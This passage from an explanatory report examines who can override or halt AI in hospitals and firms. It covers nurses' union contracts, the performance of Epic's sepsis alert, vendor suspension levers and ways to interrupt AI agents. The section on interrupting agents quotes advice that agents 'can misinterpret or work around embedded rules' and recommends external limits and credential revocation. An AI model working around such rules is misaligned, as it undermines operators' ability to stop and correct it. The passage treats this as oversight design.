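According to Scientific American, UC Davis Health, where Beebe works, introduced the BioButton in its bone marrow transplant unit in 2023 and called it "transformational". The BioButton is a small sensor worn on the chest that continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Before the launch, Beebe used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion. Nurses wanted to know how the sensor would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. She says managers had few clear answers. They told nurses it could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but Beebe thought the signs it measured would change only after the patient had slurred speech or was hard to wake.

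The pilot went ahead anyway. Beebe says the alerts were vague and often led to nothing, and after about a year the hospital stopped using the sensors. She says the hospital found that nurses detected trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the BioButton did. UC Davis says it tested the sensor alongside its existing monitors and didn't adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage.

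Both explanations could be true, since a new alert adds little when nurses already spot problems quickly. But the hospital doesn't credit the nurses' objections with ending the pilot, and Beebe's request for a discussion didn't prevent it from starting. The case is better evidence for the value of pilots than for nurses' power. Because the old monitors were still running, managers only had to decide against buying the new system, not halt one that the unit relied on. The sepsis alert, by contrast, was already part of a hospital protocol, and Beebe had only minutes to object to it.

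### How many nurses say they can't override

National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 nurses and members between January 18 and March 4, 2024, according to ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*. Sixty percent didn't trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* adds that 29 percent said they couldn't override the AI with their own clinical judgment. The article doesn't specify whether the 29 percent is of all respondents or only of those whose hospital used such a tool.

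An earlier survey by the same union shows that this makes a big difference. Of 1,042 nurses, 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. The table below shows how that group answered a further question about overriding, as reported by Becker's Hospital Review, and converts the answers into shares of everyone surveyed.

| Could the nurse override the algorithm? | Share of those prompted | Share of all 1,042 |
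|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17% | 4% |
| Only with a doctor's or supervisor's permission | 34% | 8% |
| No | 31% | 7% |

Among nurses who had faced the problem, those who needed permission to override or couldn't override at all outnumbered those who could do so without permission by almost four to one. But they made up only about 15 percent of all respondents. The two surveys can't show a trend, because their questions differed.

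A union survey probably attracts nurses who are unhappy about AI, and this union is not neutral. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, describes National Nurses United as one of the earliest and most forceful labour voices against AI in its members' workplaces. The survey also measures what nurses believe about their authority, and Beebe's case shows that a hospital may disagree. Figures on overriding AI are hard to find outside the union. Healthcare Brew's publisher surveyed 277 healthcare workers and found that 83 percent wanted more regulation of AI, but this doesn't show whether they could override it.

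A hospital could get better evidence from its own records by counting alerts, the actions that followed and the reasons staff gave for not acting. That would also show whether nurses and managers understand the rules the same way.

### What nurses have won by contract

Beebe's employer, the University of California, has one of the clearest clauses on AI in its contract with the California Nurses Association, which runs from November 2025 to January 2030 (University of California, 2026). Under Article 42, the use of technology "shall not limit the Nurse's exercise of clinical judgment". Nurses from a professional practice committee may help select, design, build and validate new technology that affects nursing care. National Nurses United calls this "a central role" in a press release, which is stronger than the clause's wording. The committee's nurses "recommend" measures, and management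 keeps the right to introduce new equipment under Article 33.

The promise about clinical judgment may still help a nurse in Beebe's position. Management's decisions are open to a grievance if they violate an express provision of the contract, so a nurse disciplined for disregarding an alert could cite Article 42. An arbitrator might then have to decide whether requiring her to call a doctor first "limits" her judgment or only adds a second opinion. The clause also has precedents. The University of California's previous contract, which covered the BioButton pilot, already had an article on new technology (University of California, 2025), and National Nurses United has promoted similar language for years.

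The table compares this contract with Kaiser's AI agreement and a 2026 contract at St. Mary Medical Center in Pennsylvania, published in *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2026) by PASNAP, the state nurses' union.

| Right | University of California | Kaiser Permanente | St. Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nurses may join in when the university is considering new clinical technology | Task force hears of plans that affect two or more regions; unions hear of new AI that monitors staff | No separate article on technology |
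| Consultation | Nurses take part from selection to validation, and recommend | Task force and local teams discuss and recommend | Joint committee recommends; the chief nursing officer answers in writing within 30 days |
| Override | Technology may not limit clinical judgment | "The ability to intervene, as appropriate" | No separate article on technology |
| Protection from discipline | Indirect, through a grievance | Nothing in the AI agreement | Just cause, as for any discipline |
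| Halt | None in the technology article | None | Management may change its methods of operation |

Nurses at St. Mary's have a small but useful right to a written answer by a deadline. If they warn that an alert misfires on dialysis patients and the chief nursing officer replies that the hospital will keep it, the nurses have a record of who knew about the problem and when.

The University of California and St. Mary contracts also ban strikes and other interruptions of work while the contracts are in force. One nurse can object to an alert for one patient, but if a whole ward refused to use the software, the hospital could argue that the nurses were breaking their contract.

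National Nurses United also tells nurses to record objections to technology on an "assignment despite objection" (ADO) form. A nurse who files one still does the work. The form may protect her if the patient is harmed, but it doesn't stop the system from being used.

The wording of several other contracts isn't public, so their strength is harder to judge. About 1,600 nurses at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, settled a contract in 2024. Healthcare Brew, relying on the union, reports that the hospital can't use AI without the union's approval. That would be a sign-off, by far the strongest right in any of these contracts. But National Nurses United, which negotiated the contract in talks covering 17 hospitals owned by the HCA chain, said only that nurses would "have a say in the implementation" of AI when it announced new HCA contracts. Unions rarely undersell what they have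 won, so the nurses more likely got a say than a sign-off.

In 2025, nurses at South Shore University Hospital on Long Island won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it. Pat Kane, the executive director of the New York State Nurses Association, calls this a first for nurses' contracts in the state. Kane doesn't say whether the hospital needs the nurses' approval or can go ahead if they object.

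Nearly 15,000 New York City nurses went on strike at three private hospital systems on January 12, 2026. *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards* (Marcelo and Peltz, 2026) reports that nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified new contracts on February 11, while those at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a similar proposal and stayed on strike longer. By the end of February, every contract included AI guardrails for the first time, according to *NYC nurses strike sees wins, but some nurses say contracts fall short* (HealthLeaders, 2026). Neither report quotes the guardrails. The nurses also struck over pay, staffing and safety, so the strike doesn't show how much they would give up for a say over AI.

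Nurses at Munson Hospital in Traverse City, Michigan, reached a tentative agreement in June 2026 that included AI guardrails. According to Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026), the hospital hadn't yet bought AI diagnostic or note-taking tools for nursing. That was a good time to bargain because no manager had to defend a purchase. James Walker, a nurse on the bargaining committee, gave the example of a blood pressure cuff that isn't on properly. If software records the reading and nobody checks it, the error can lead to a wrong decision.

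The latest contract is at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh, where a union of about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners ratified it in October 2026. Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*, reports that the contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) places it among several recent labour contracts that reflect healthcare workers' concerns about AI. Staffing ratios stop the hospital from using AI as a reason to give each nurse more patients, but they don't help a nurse who thinks an alert is wrong.

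These contracts are probably still unusual. According to the DAIR Institute's *Contract Language*, Lisa Kresge of the UC Berkeley Labor Center reviewed more than 500 union contracts from many industries and collected technology clauses from over 175 of them. Many of those clauses cover technology in general, and most American nurses have no union contract.

### Kaiser's ten-member task force

The most elaborate agreement is between Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit health system with more than 240,000 employees, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of those employees, including nurses, technicians and service staff. They reached it in 2025. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the negotiations and reprint the agreement in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*.

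A task force of five union and five management members will deal with AI projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regions. It will share information, discuss plans and concerns, support rollouts, guide training and make recommendations. One of the expected outcomes is "successful, accelerated, and sustainable implementation". The text gives the task force no power to reject, delay or suspend a system, and doesn't oblige management to follow its recommendations or explain why it hasn't.

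The clause closest to an override is in the preamble, which states that AI is to complement clinical judgment "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". The clause leaves open who may intervene and who decides whether an intervention was appropriate, so a nurse and a manager could both quote it in a dispute over an alert.

The negotiators spent more than 150 hours on AI and disagreed mainly about timing. The unions wanted to be involved from the moment Kaiser defined a problem that AI might solve. Management doubted this was feasible because some plans were confidential and many departments made their own technology decisions. The final text says employees' input "may include" problem identification and design, which allows management to wait until later to ask for it.

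Kochan and colleagues think workers will have a real opportunity to influence decisions, partly because the task force is supposed to include senior leaders. They list making sure that its management members are the executives who decide on technology spending as a step still to take. Those executives could find a recommendation hard to ignore, but if Kaiser sends people without a budget, the task force will mostly pass messages to those who have one. Kochan has studied Kaiser's partnership with its unions since 1997 and presented a framework for worker involvement to both sides before the talks, so the report is well informed but sympathetic.

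Even without a veto, the agreement can give nurses some influence over clinical AI. Nurses who join the design early can prevent faults that would be hard to get fixed later, for example by asking what a sepsis alert does for dialysis patients. The agreement also preserves local bargaining over a new system's effects on staff, which could slow a rollout, much as a French works council can delay one by insisting on a consultation.

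The agreement doesn't cover all of Kaiser's nurses, many of whom belong to other unions. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at its hospital in Modesto, told Scientific American he estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser says it tests and monitors the tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams. But Mitchell objects to having to check every alert, and a right to disagree with the result wouldn't remove that work.

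### Who can switch a model off

Hospitals increasingly have AI committees, which typically include doctors with IT duties, data scientists, and staff from IT, compliance and patient safety. They may also include a nurse, often a senior manager who no longer works at the bedside. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that recommends formal AI governance involving people from several of these fields. Hospitals still choose the members and decide how much power to give them.

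A committee can have real authority. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a case at the University of Michigan's hospital early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Fevers caused by the new virus set off the hospital's sepsis alert in patients who didn't have the bacterial infections it was meant to catch. The hospital's AI committee deactivated the model behind the alert in April 2020. Unlike Hart, the committee had a formal right to act and a view of the whole hospital. A hospital without such a committee might have left the decision to whichever IT manager maintained the records system.

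Committees often lack the evidence they need. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, found that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44 percent had checked for bias. Where hospitals haven't made these checks, the main evidence may come from a nurse who reports that an alert keeps misfiring, and a committee without nurses may never hear about the problem.

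Several people inside hospitals agree that nurses are brought in too late. Maxim Topaz, a nurse and professor at Columbia University, told Interlochen Public Radio that managers and procurement staff often choose a technology and then hand it down to the nurses who will use it. At Stanford, chief data scientist Nigam Shah staffed his team with doctors, and added nurses after the chief nursing officer, who had the standing to insist, objected. Shah now advises asking nurses first and believing them if the doctors disagree, because "they know what's really happening". The American Nurses Association (2026) has since called for nurse-led guardrails on AI in healthcare, after a meeting of nursing leaders that April.

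### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

Duke University Hospital gave nurses a larger role in AI than most hospitals do. In 2018 it introduced Sepsis Watch, a model that estimates emergency department patients' risk of sepsis. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied it in *Repairing Innovation* (2020). Rapid-response nurses monitored the model's results on a tablet. When it flagged a patient, the nurse checked the record and telephoned the emergency doctor. The doctor decided whether to treat the patient for sepsis, and the nurse then followed up on the treatment.

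These calls went against the usual hierarchy. The nurses also worked outside the emergency department, so the doctor might get a call from a nurse they didn't know about a patient that nurse hadn't examined. The model gave no reasons for its score, so nurses looked for some in the patient's record. They also picked a good moment to call and adapted their tone to the doctor.

Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", meaning fixing the disruption a new technology causes so that people can use it. The hospital hadn't fully planned for this work, and outsiders could easily miss it because a successful call looked like a success for the algorithm.

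Duke's nurses had less room than the Dutch intelligence officers to replace the predictions with their own advice, because each alert concerned a particular patient and a doctor made the final decision. They controlled how the doctor heard about the alert, which gave them some influence, but they had no formal power to override it or switch it off.

Duke's design also spared the emergency doctors another automatic alarm and had a skilled nurse review every alert before it could interrupt anyone. A hospital that copied the software but not the nurses' role would get only part of what Duke had. However, Elish and Watkins studied one well-resourced hospital, and nurses' time is expensive. A hospital short of nurses might reasonably worry about assigning some of them to phone doctors about a model's alerts.

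### What state law adds

State laws on clinical AI mostly govern who may make decisions about patients and contain little about a nurse's right to disagree with a system. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers can't let AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary; a licensed professional must make that decision. The law covers insurers' reviews, so it wouldn't have helped Beebe. Since September 2025, Texas has required clinicians who use AI for diagnosis to review its output, but the requirement doesn't protect them from an employer who wants them to accept the result. In Pennsylvania, House Bill 1925, introduced in 2025, would require a human to make the final decision when insurers, hospitals or clinicians use AI. In a hospital, that human would often be a doctor.

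Older nursing rules can be more useful. California's competence standards for registered nurses include acting as the patient's advocate by trying to change decisions against the patient's interests. State law also forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who complain about the quality of care. A California nurse who challenges an alert can therefore say that she is doing what her licence requires. But like Nevada's protections for nurses who refuse a task, these rules don't let her suspend an alert for other patients. She also has to prove afterwards that her objection was a professional one, possibly in a dispute that lasts months.

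### The case for mandatory protocols

Hospitals have good reasons to make nurses respond to alerts. Sepsis can kill within hours, and its early signs are easy to miss on a busy ward. New York has required hospitals to use sepsis protocols since 2013, after 12-year-old Rory Staunton died of sepsis that doctors had failed to recognize. Jeremy Kahn and colleagues (2019) compared New York with four states without such a rule, and found that New York's sepsis death rate ended up about 3 percentage points lower than the other states' trend would predict. New York hospitals may have improved for other reasons too. Three large trials in 2014 and 2015 found that a strict protocol for septic shock saved no more lives than usual care, although usual care by then included early antibiotics and fluids.

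Some evidence supports the kind of alerts that Mitchell finds tiresome. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied the gradual introduction of an early-warning system at 19 Kaiser hospitals in Northern California, where nurses in a central team reviewed alerts and called the wards. After adjustment for other differences, patients who reached the alert threshold were about 16 percent less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals that had the system. Kaiser didn't choose the order of hospitals at random, so some of the gap may have another cause. But a system that gives false alarms half the time is still worth using if its other alerts save lives.

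The stories about nurses and alerts are also selective. Beebe and Hart were confident and, as far as anyone can tell, right. A nurse who dismissed a true alert and whose patient then died is much less likely to tell a reporter. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. A right to override alerts would do little for a nurse who never doubts them, while a protocol at least ensures that the patient gets the standard treatment.

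But nurses' judgment contains information that the monitors lack. A team at Columbia University built a model called Concern, which treats a nurse's extra checks and worried notes as signs that a patient is getting worse. Becker's Hospital Review reported early results suggesting that it gave warning 5 to 26 hours sooner than traditional methods. Sarah Rossetti and colleagues (2025) reported a later trial that randomly assigned hospital units to use it or not. Patients in the units that used it had about a third lower risk of death. If nurses' worry predicts that a patient is in danger, their lack of worry is probably also evidence about the patient's condition.

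Whether a protocol should be mandatory depends largely on what it orders. The threshold from the model of stopping work applies to both nurses' cases, though the numbers here are again invented. If missing sepsis would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary blood test, the test is worth doing whenever the chance of sepsis is above about 1 percent. Even if Beebe was nearly certain that the alert was wrong, the hospital could have been right to want the test. The negative result doesn't settle whether it was right, since most tests at that threshold should be negative. Her patient's leukaemia could also have made an infection more dangerous.

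Hart's case is different because the fluids could harm a dialysis patient. If giving them wrongly were half as bad as wrongly withholding them, a nurse should start them only when the chance that the patient needs them is above one in three, and a nurse can't establish that from an alert and a glance at a protocol.

A hospital could therefore require nurses to examine every patient the alert flags, make the blood test the default, and let a nurse hold back a risky treatment while a doctor decides. The doctor would need to answer within minutes, since waiting is dangerous too. The hospital should also record every override and later check whether it was right. If nurses were right about dialysis patients nine times out of ten, the AI committee would have grounds to switch the alert off for those patients.

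## Halting a system that a vendor supplies

When a hospital committee decides to switch off a sepsis alert for dialysis patients, a vendor has usually written the software and keeps the code, much of the evidence about how well the alert works, and the ability to change the alert with an update. The hospital can still stop the alert in several ways, but different departments control them and some take months.

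### Five ways to stop it

| Lever | Who usually holds it | What it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the output | The user | One output at a time | Extra time on each case, and possible discipline |
| Switch off the feature | IT, on the order of a manager or committee | The feature, for everyone or for one group | Staff lose whatever the feature did well |
| Revoke its credentials and data access | Security or IT | Whatever the system does with the organization's data | Tasks stop halfway, and other software may break |
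| Suspend the contract | Procurement and legal | Payments and new work | Notice periods, fees and possibly a lawsuit |
| Ask the vendor to withdraw or correct it | Procurement or legal, with evidence from users and IT | The fault, for every customer | A long wait, with no guarantee of a result |

A nurse or recruiter can often override a vendor's system only by ignoring its output. If a whole ward learns to ignore an alert, the hospital has halted it in practice without deciding to. But new nurses will still follow the alert, and managers will still think it is in use.

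The University of Michigan's hospital used the second lever in April 2020, when it deactivated a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, which also supplies its electronic records. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the pause came after nurses complained of too many alerts, within four weeks of the hospital's first COVID-19 patient. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9 percent three weeks before the first case to 21 percent three weeks after it. The hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients by then, but 43 percent more alerts. The nurses were therefore right about the volume, though the study didn't check how many of the alerts were accurate.

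The nurses' complaints reached the hospital's AI committee. Karandeep Singh, a physician who also researches medical software, headed the committee, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital apparently didn't need Epic's consent to halt the system.

A hospital can also hide an alert while the model keeps scoring patients. Staff can then see whether the model has improved before they bring the alert back.

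Even when a product has no off switch, security staff can usually cut off its access to the organization's data in minutes by cancelling the account or digital key it uses. This is easy if only the AI system uses the account. If other programs share it, cancelling it may also stop them, including ones as important as payroll. Cutting off access doesn't retrieve data that the vendor already holds.

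Suspending a contract mostly puts pressure on the vendor. It may not stop the software, since the licence can keep working during a legal dispute. Asking the vendor for a correction is the only option that can fix the fault for other customers. The AI Act will require European deployers to suspend a dangerous use and report the danger, but a vendor may still need months to find the cause.

### Interrupting an AI agent

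By the time an employee reads an AI agent's output, the agent may already have sent the email or changed the record. Ignoring the output is then not enough, and someone has to switch the agent off or cut its access. To do that quickly, security staff need a list of running agents and a separate account for each one. They also need a record of what the agent finished before it stopped. Otherwise, if an agent that pays invoices stops between making a payment and recording it, an employee may pay the same bill twice.

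Much of the data on how many organizations can interrupt an agent comes from companies that sell the controls. ISACA's poll, in which most respondents didn't know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system, is more independent, but it covered AI systems in general. Probably fewer organizations can reliably stop an agent than can stop a chatbot, because an agent's work is spread over more accounts and programs.

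Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which sells tools for building agents, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organizations about adopting AI. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS advises requiring human approval for agents' work at first and setting security limits outside the agent, because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules". AWS has an interest in selling those limits, but the advice is sound, because cancelling an agent's password cuts off its access even if the agent misreads an instruction to stop.

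The interviews also showed that some organizations still use approval processes designed for six-month IT projects, a problem that no technical control solves. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. Slow approval can therefore make an agent harder to halt later, because security staff can't cancel the access of an agent they have never heard of.

### What outside tests found about Epic's sepsis alert

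A deployer needs evidence before it switches off a system that may save lives, and the vendor often has most of that evidence. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, hospitals could use Epic's sepsis model without prior review by the Food and Drug Administration, and nobody had to report its failures centrally. A hospital whose nurses complained had no easy way to find out whether nurses elsewhere were complaining too.

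*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, published in 2021 by Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues, is the best-known independent test of Epic's sepsis model. It covered more than 38,000 stays at Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The main measure was the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, for which random scoring would give 50 percent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, and the Michigan team found 63 percent.

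At the alert threshold the hospital used, Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. It still sent alerts on 18 percent of all patients, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. If staff rechecked a patient at every alert, they would do 109 checks to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

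Part of the gap comes from how Epic defined its target. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognized. Singh's team excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

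According to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital must do before using the model, and had picked a low threshold that produces more false alarms. The objection to the threshold is weak, because the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and with a higher one the model would have missed more than the 67 percent of cases it did miss. The 63 percent figure doesn't depend on a threshold. Tuning might have helped, and the later version, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients, suggests that it does.

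Epic's better argument was that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert. If missing sepsis is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary check, that rate justifies checking each flagged patient once.

Epic also said customers could see the full formula and its accuracy figures on a website for users. If so, hospitals had more information than critics implied. But hospitals can't tell from a formula how well a model works on their own patients, and outsiders can't easily check figures on a customers' website.

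Later studies mostly confirmed the Michigan result for the original model and found the new model better. The figures below use the same measure, and the last column is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis.

| Test | Version | Score | Flagged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | Original | 76–83% | – |
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | Original | 63% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Original | 65–84% | 7–14% |
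| The same four systems | New | 82–92% | 13–26% |

The last two rows come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which compared both versions at thresholds that caught 60 percent of cases. The right threshold varied from 14 to 37 points out of 100 across the four systems, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. A separate review of 22 outside studies of Epic's models put the sepsis model at 65 percent. Epic replied that the studies were mostly of its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

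The 2021 study may not have caused Epic to replace the model. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it had started work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, and released it in August 2022. Earlier complaints from customers may have prompted the work, or Epic may have planned an upgrade anyway. Either way, customers waited eighteen months from the start of that work for the correction.

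Many hospitals kept using the original Epic sepsis model. Harris Health in Houston introduced it in December 2022, after the critical study and the new version had both come out. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) examined about 146,000 emergency visits there and found that the alert flagged 14.7 percent of cases in the six hours before sepsis began and gave doctors a median warning of zero minutes. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals had the new model, but more than 100 organizations still had the old one.

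Michigan appears to have resumed using the original version after the 2020 pause. Wong and colleagues report that all four of their sites used that version for live alerts until they switched to the new one, and Michigan switched only in late 2024. By then, another local study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024), had found that the model couldn't tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began. Hospitals are judged on their sepsis results, and a committee may prefer a poor alert to none. Outside evidence gave Michigan's committee good reasons to act but no replacement for the model.

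### Bundled features and work that depends on them

Epic's sepsis model runs inside the software that holds the hospital's records. Singh argued in 2021 that Epic deserved more scrutiny because it both controlled this platform and developed models for it. A hospital can turn off the model's alert, but it can't credibly threaten to leave Epic over one bad model, since replacing a records system takes years. Procurement staff therefore have much less leverage over Epic than over a small vendor, which they can threaten with the loss of a contract.

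Bundled features can also bypass the original sign-off. If a vendor adds an AI summary to software the company already uses, procurement may have no purchase to review and the privacy team may have no new project to assess. An employee who sees a new button may be the first to notice. Where the vendor allows it, IT departments can reduce this problem by keeping new AI features off until someone has approved them.

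Once staff rely on a system, even a brief stop becomes difficult. Wong and colleagues say the ideal comparison would have run both sepsis models without showing anyone the alerts, but they couldn't do this because the hospitals depended on the models for patient care. These were large health systems with researchers who wanted to do the test, so a small hospital would probably find it even harder.

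A written backup plan is weak evidence that work can continue without the system. A recruitment team could test this by turning off its ranking software for one day each quarter and reading applications by hand. The team would lose some time, but it would learn how many people it needs to do this and might find good applicants whom the software had ranked too low for anyone to notice.

### What the contract allows

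Contracts for online software commonly let the vendor suspend a customer that doesn't pay or that threatens the service's security. The customer can generally stop using the software at any time, but it often has to keep paying until the term ends, which penalizes stopping even if the contract never mentions a penalty. For example, a manager who halts the system in the second month of a three-year contract may have to explain 34 months of fees for something nobody uses.

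Some licences also forbid customers to publish performance tests without the vendor's consent, so each customer has to find the same fault on its own. The nurses' union contracts do not help much either, because they bind the hospital and not its supplier.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gives financial firms stronger rights against their technology suppliers. Contracts must allow the firm to terminate in certain cases, such as a serious breach or proven weaknesses in how the supplier manages risk. For critical functions, firms also need a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting their business. But an overseer who only suspects a fault needs a quicker and less drastic option than ending the contract.

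A right to suspend could look like this invented clause:

> The customer's named AI lead may suspend any AI feature immediately, for some or all users, on reasonable suspicion of harm. Fees for that feature stop after five working days. The supplier will keep the rest of the service running and provide relevant error data within two working days.

The clause requires only suspicion because the supplier usually has the proof. It names a person so that staff don't spend the first day of an incident deciding who may call the vendor. It also separates the feature from the rest of the product, which matters most when the two are sold together. A large vendor could easily refuse these terms to a single clinic, so smaller organizations may have to negotiate as a group.

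Lawyers write the contract clauses on halting a vendor's system, and procurement staff negotiate them, usually before any user has seen the system fail. Neither group is likely to anticipate problems with dialysis patients or garbled interview recordings unless a nurse or recruiter is involved. A clause also won't help much if nobody on the ward knows about it.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The UK Post Office's Horizon was an accounting system, not AI, but it is a severe example of an organization trusting a vendor's software over the people who used it. The Post Office began installing the Fujitsu-built system in branches in September 1999. Postmasters ran many of these branches under contract, and the Post Office held them liable for losses Horizon showed.

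The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had known before the launch that Horizon could show false losses and gains. Postmasters began complaining about the system almost as soon as it arrived. For years the Post Office replied that Horizon's data was reliable, and used it to prosecute people for theft, fraud and false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held thousands responsible for money that had never gone missing. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation.

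A postmaster had no practical way to stop Horizon. A branch couldn't do its accounts without the system, and a postmaster who ignored a shortfall could face a demand for the money or prosecution. Only the Post Office could put pressure on Fujitsu, because it held the contract, and it had already taken Fujitsu's side.

The inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could make such errors, so Fujitsu had not simply misled its customer. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Admitting a fault would have cast doubt on its own prosecutions and on the money it had collected, so it had the same reason as Fujitsu to disbelieve the postmasters. The inquiry has promised detailed evidence on who knew what in later volumes, which it had not published by November 2026 because people it criticizes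 must first have a chance to respond.

Each postmaster also saw only one branch's accounts, and in a single branch a software error looks much like theft or carelessness. About 555 of them sued together, and a judge accepted their main claims in 2019, some twenty years after the first complaints. The Michigan nurses got a result in under four weeks. They had higher standing than postmasters accused of theft, and their hospital had much less to lose by believing them. But their complaints also went to a committee that could see problems across the whole hospital. An organization that counts complaints from all its users can find a pattern long before a court does.

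### When the vendor can withdraw the system

Dependence on a vendor also creates the opposite problem, because the vendor can limit a system that the customer wants to keep using. The most prominent case is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, in effect claiming the right to approve how its customer used the model.

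President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's court brief (2026) explains that the Pentagon made two designations under different laws, so the company had to challenge them in different courts. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one in March 2026 and ruled for Anthropic again in August, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. The government told the appeals court in Washington that this ruling had no bearing on the other designation, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

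The appeals court upheld that second designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

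According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government can decline to buy a product it dislikes. This argument is strong for a future purchase but weaker once staff depend on the product, because the vendor can change the terms when leaving is expensive. The risk the court accepted also exists with other vendors, since any vendor that runs a model on its own computers can alter or restrict it. The same control lets the vendor correct a dangerous fault for every customer within hours.

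Customers can also lose a system through a dispute that doesn't involve them. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because of the government's order about foreign nationals. Bills in Congress could make such interruptions more common. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require developers to slow, suspend or shut down systems that risk catastrophic damage. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organizations need a plan for it.

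Some deployers could avoid this by running a downloadable model on their own computers. The vendor then can't withdraw it remotely, and the deployer's IT staff control when it is shut off. The staff also have to find and fix its faults themselves, which a large bank may be able to do but a small hospital probably can't. The hospital would likely benefit more from a second supplier or a rehearsed manual procedure.

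## Who can stop a release inside an AI company

Customers who can't halt a vendor's model depend on someone inside the vendor to stop its release. At the companies that build the most advanced models, chief executives, boards and senior researchers decide whether to release a model, while safety and ethics staff mostly advise. US state laws have begun to protect some of these staff when they report a danger, but don't let them stop a release.

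### Ethics staff without a veto

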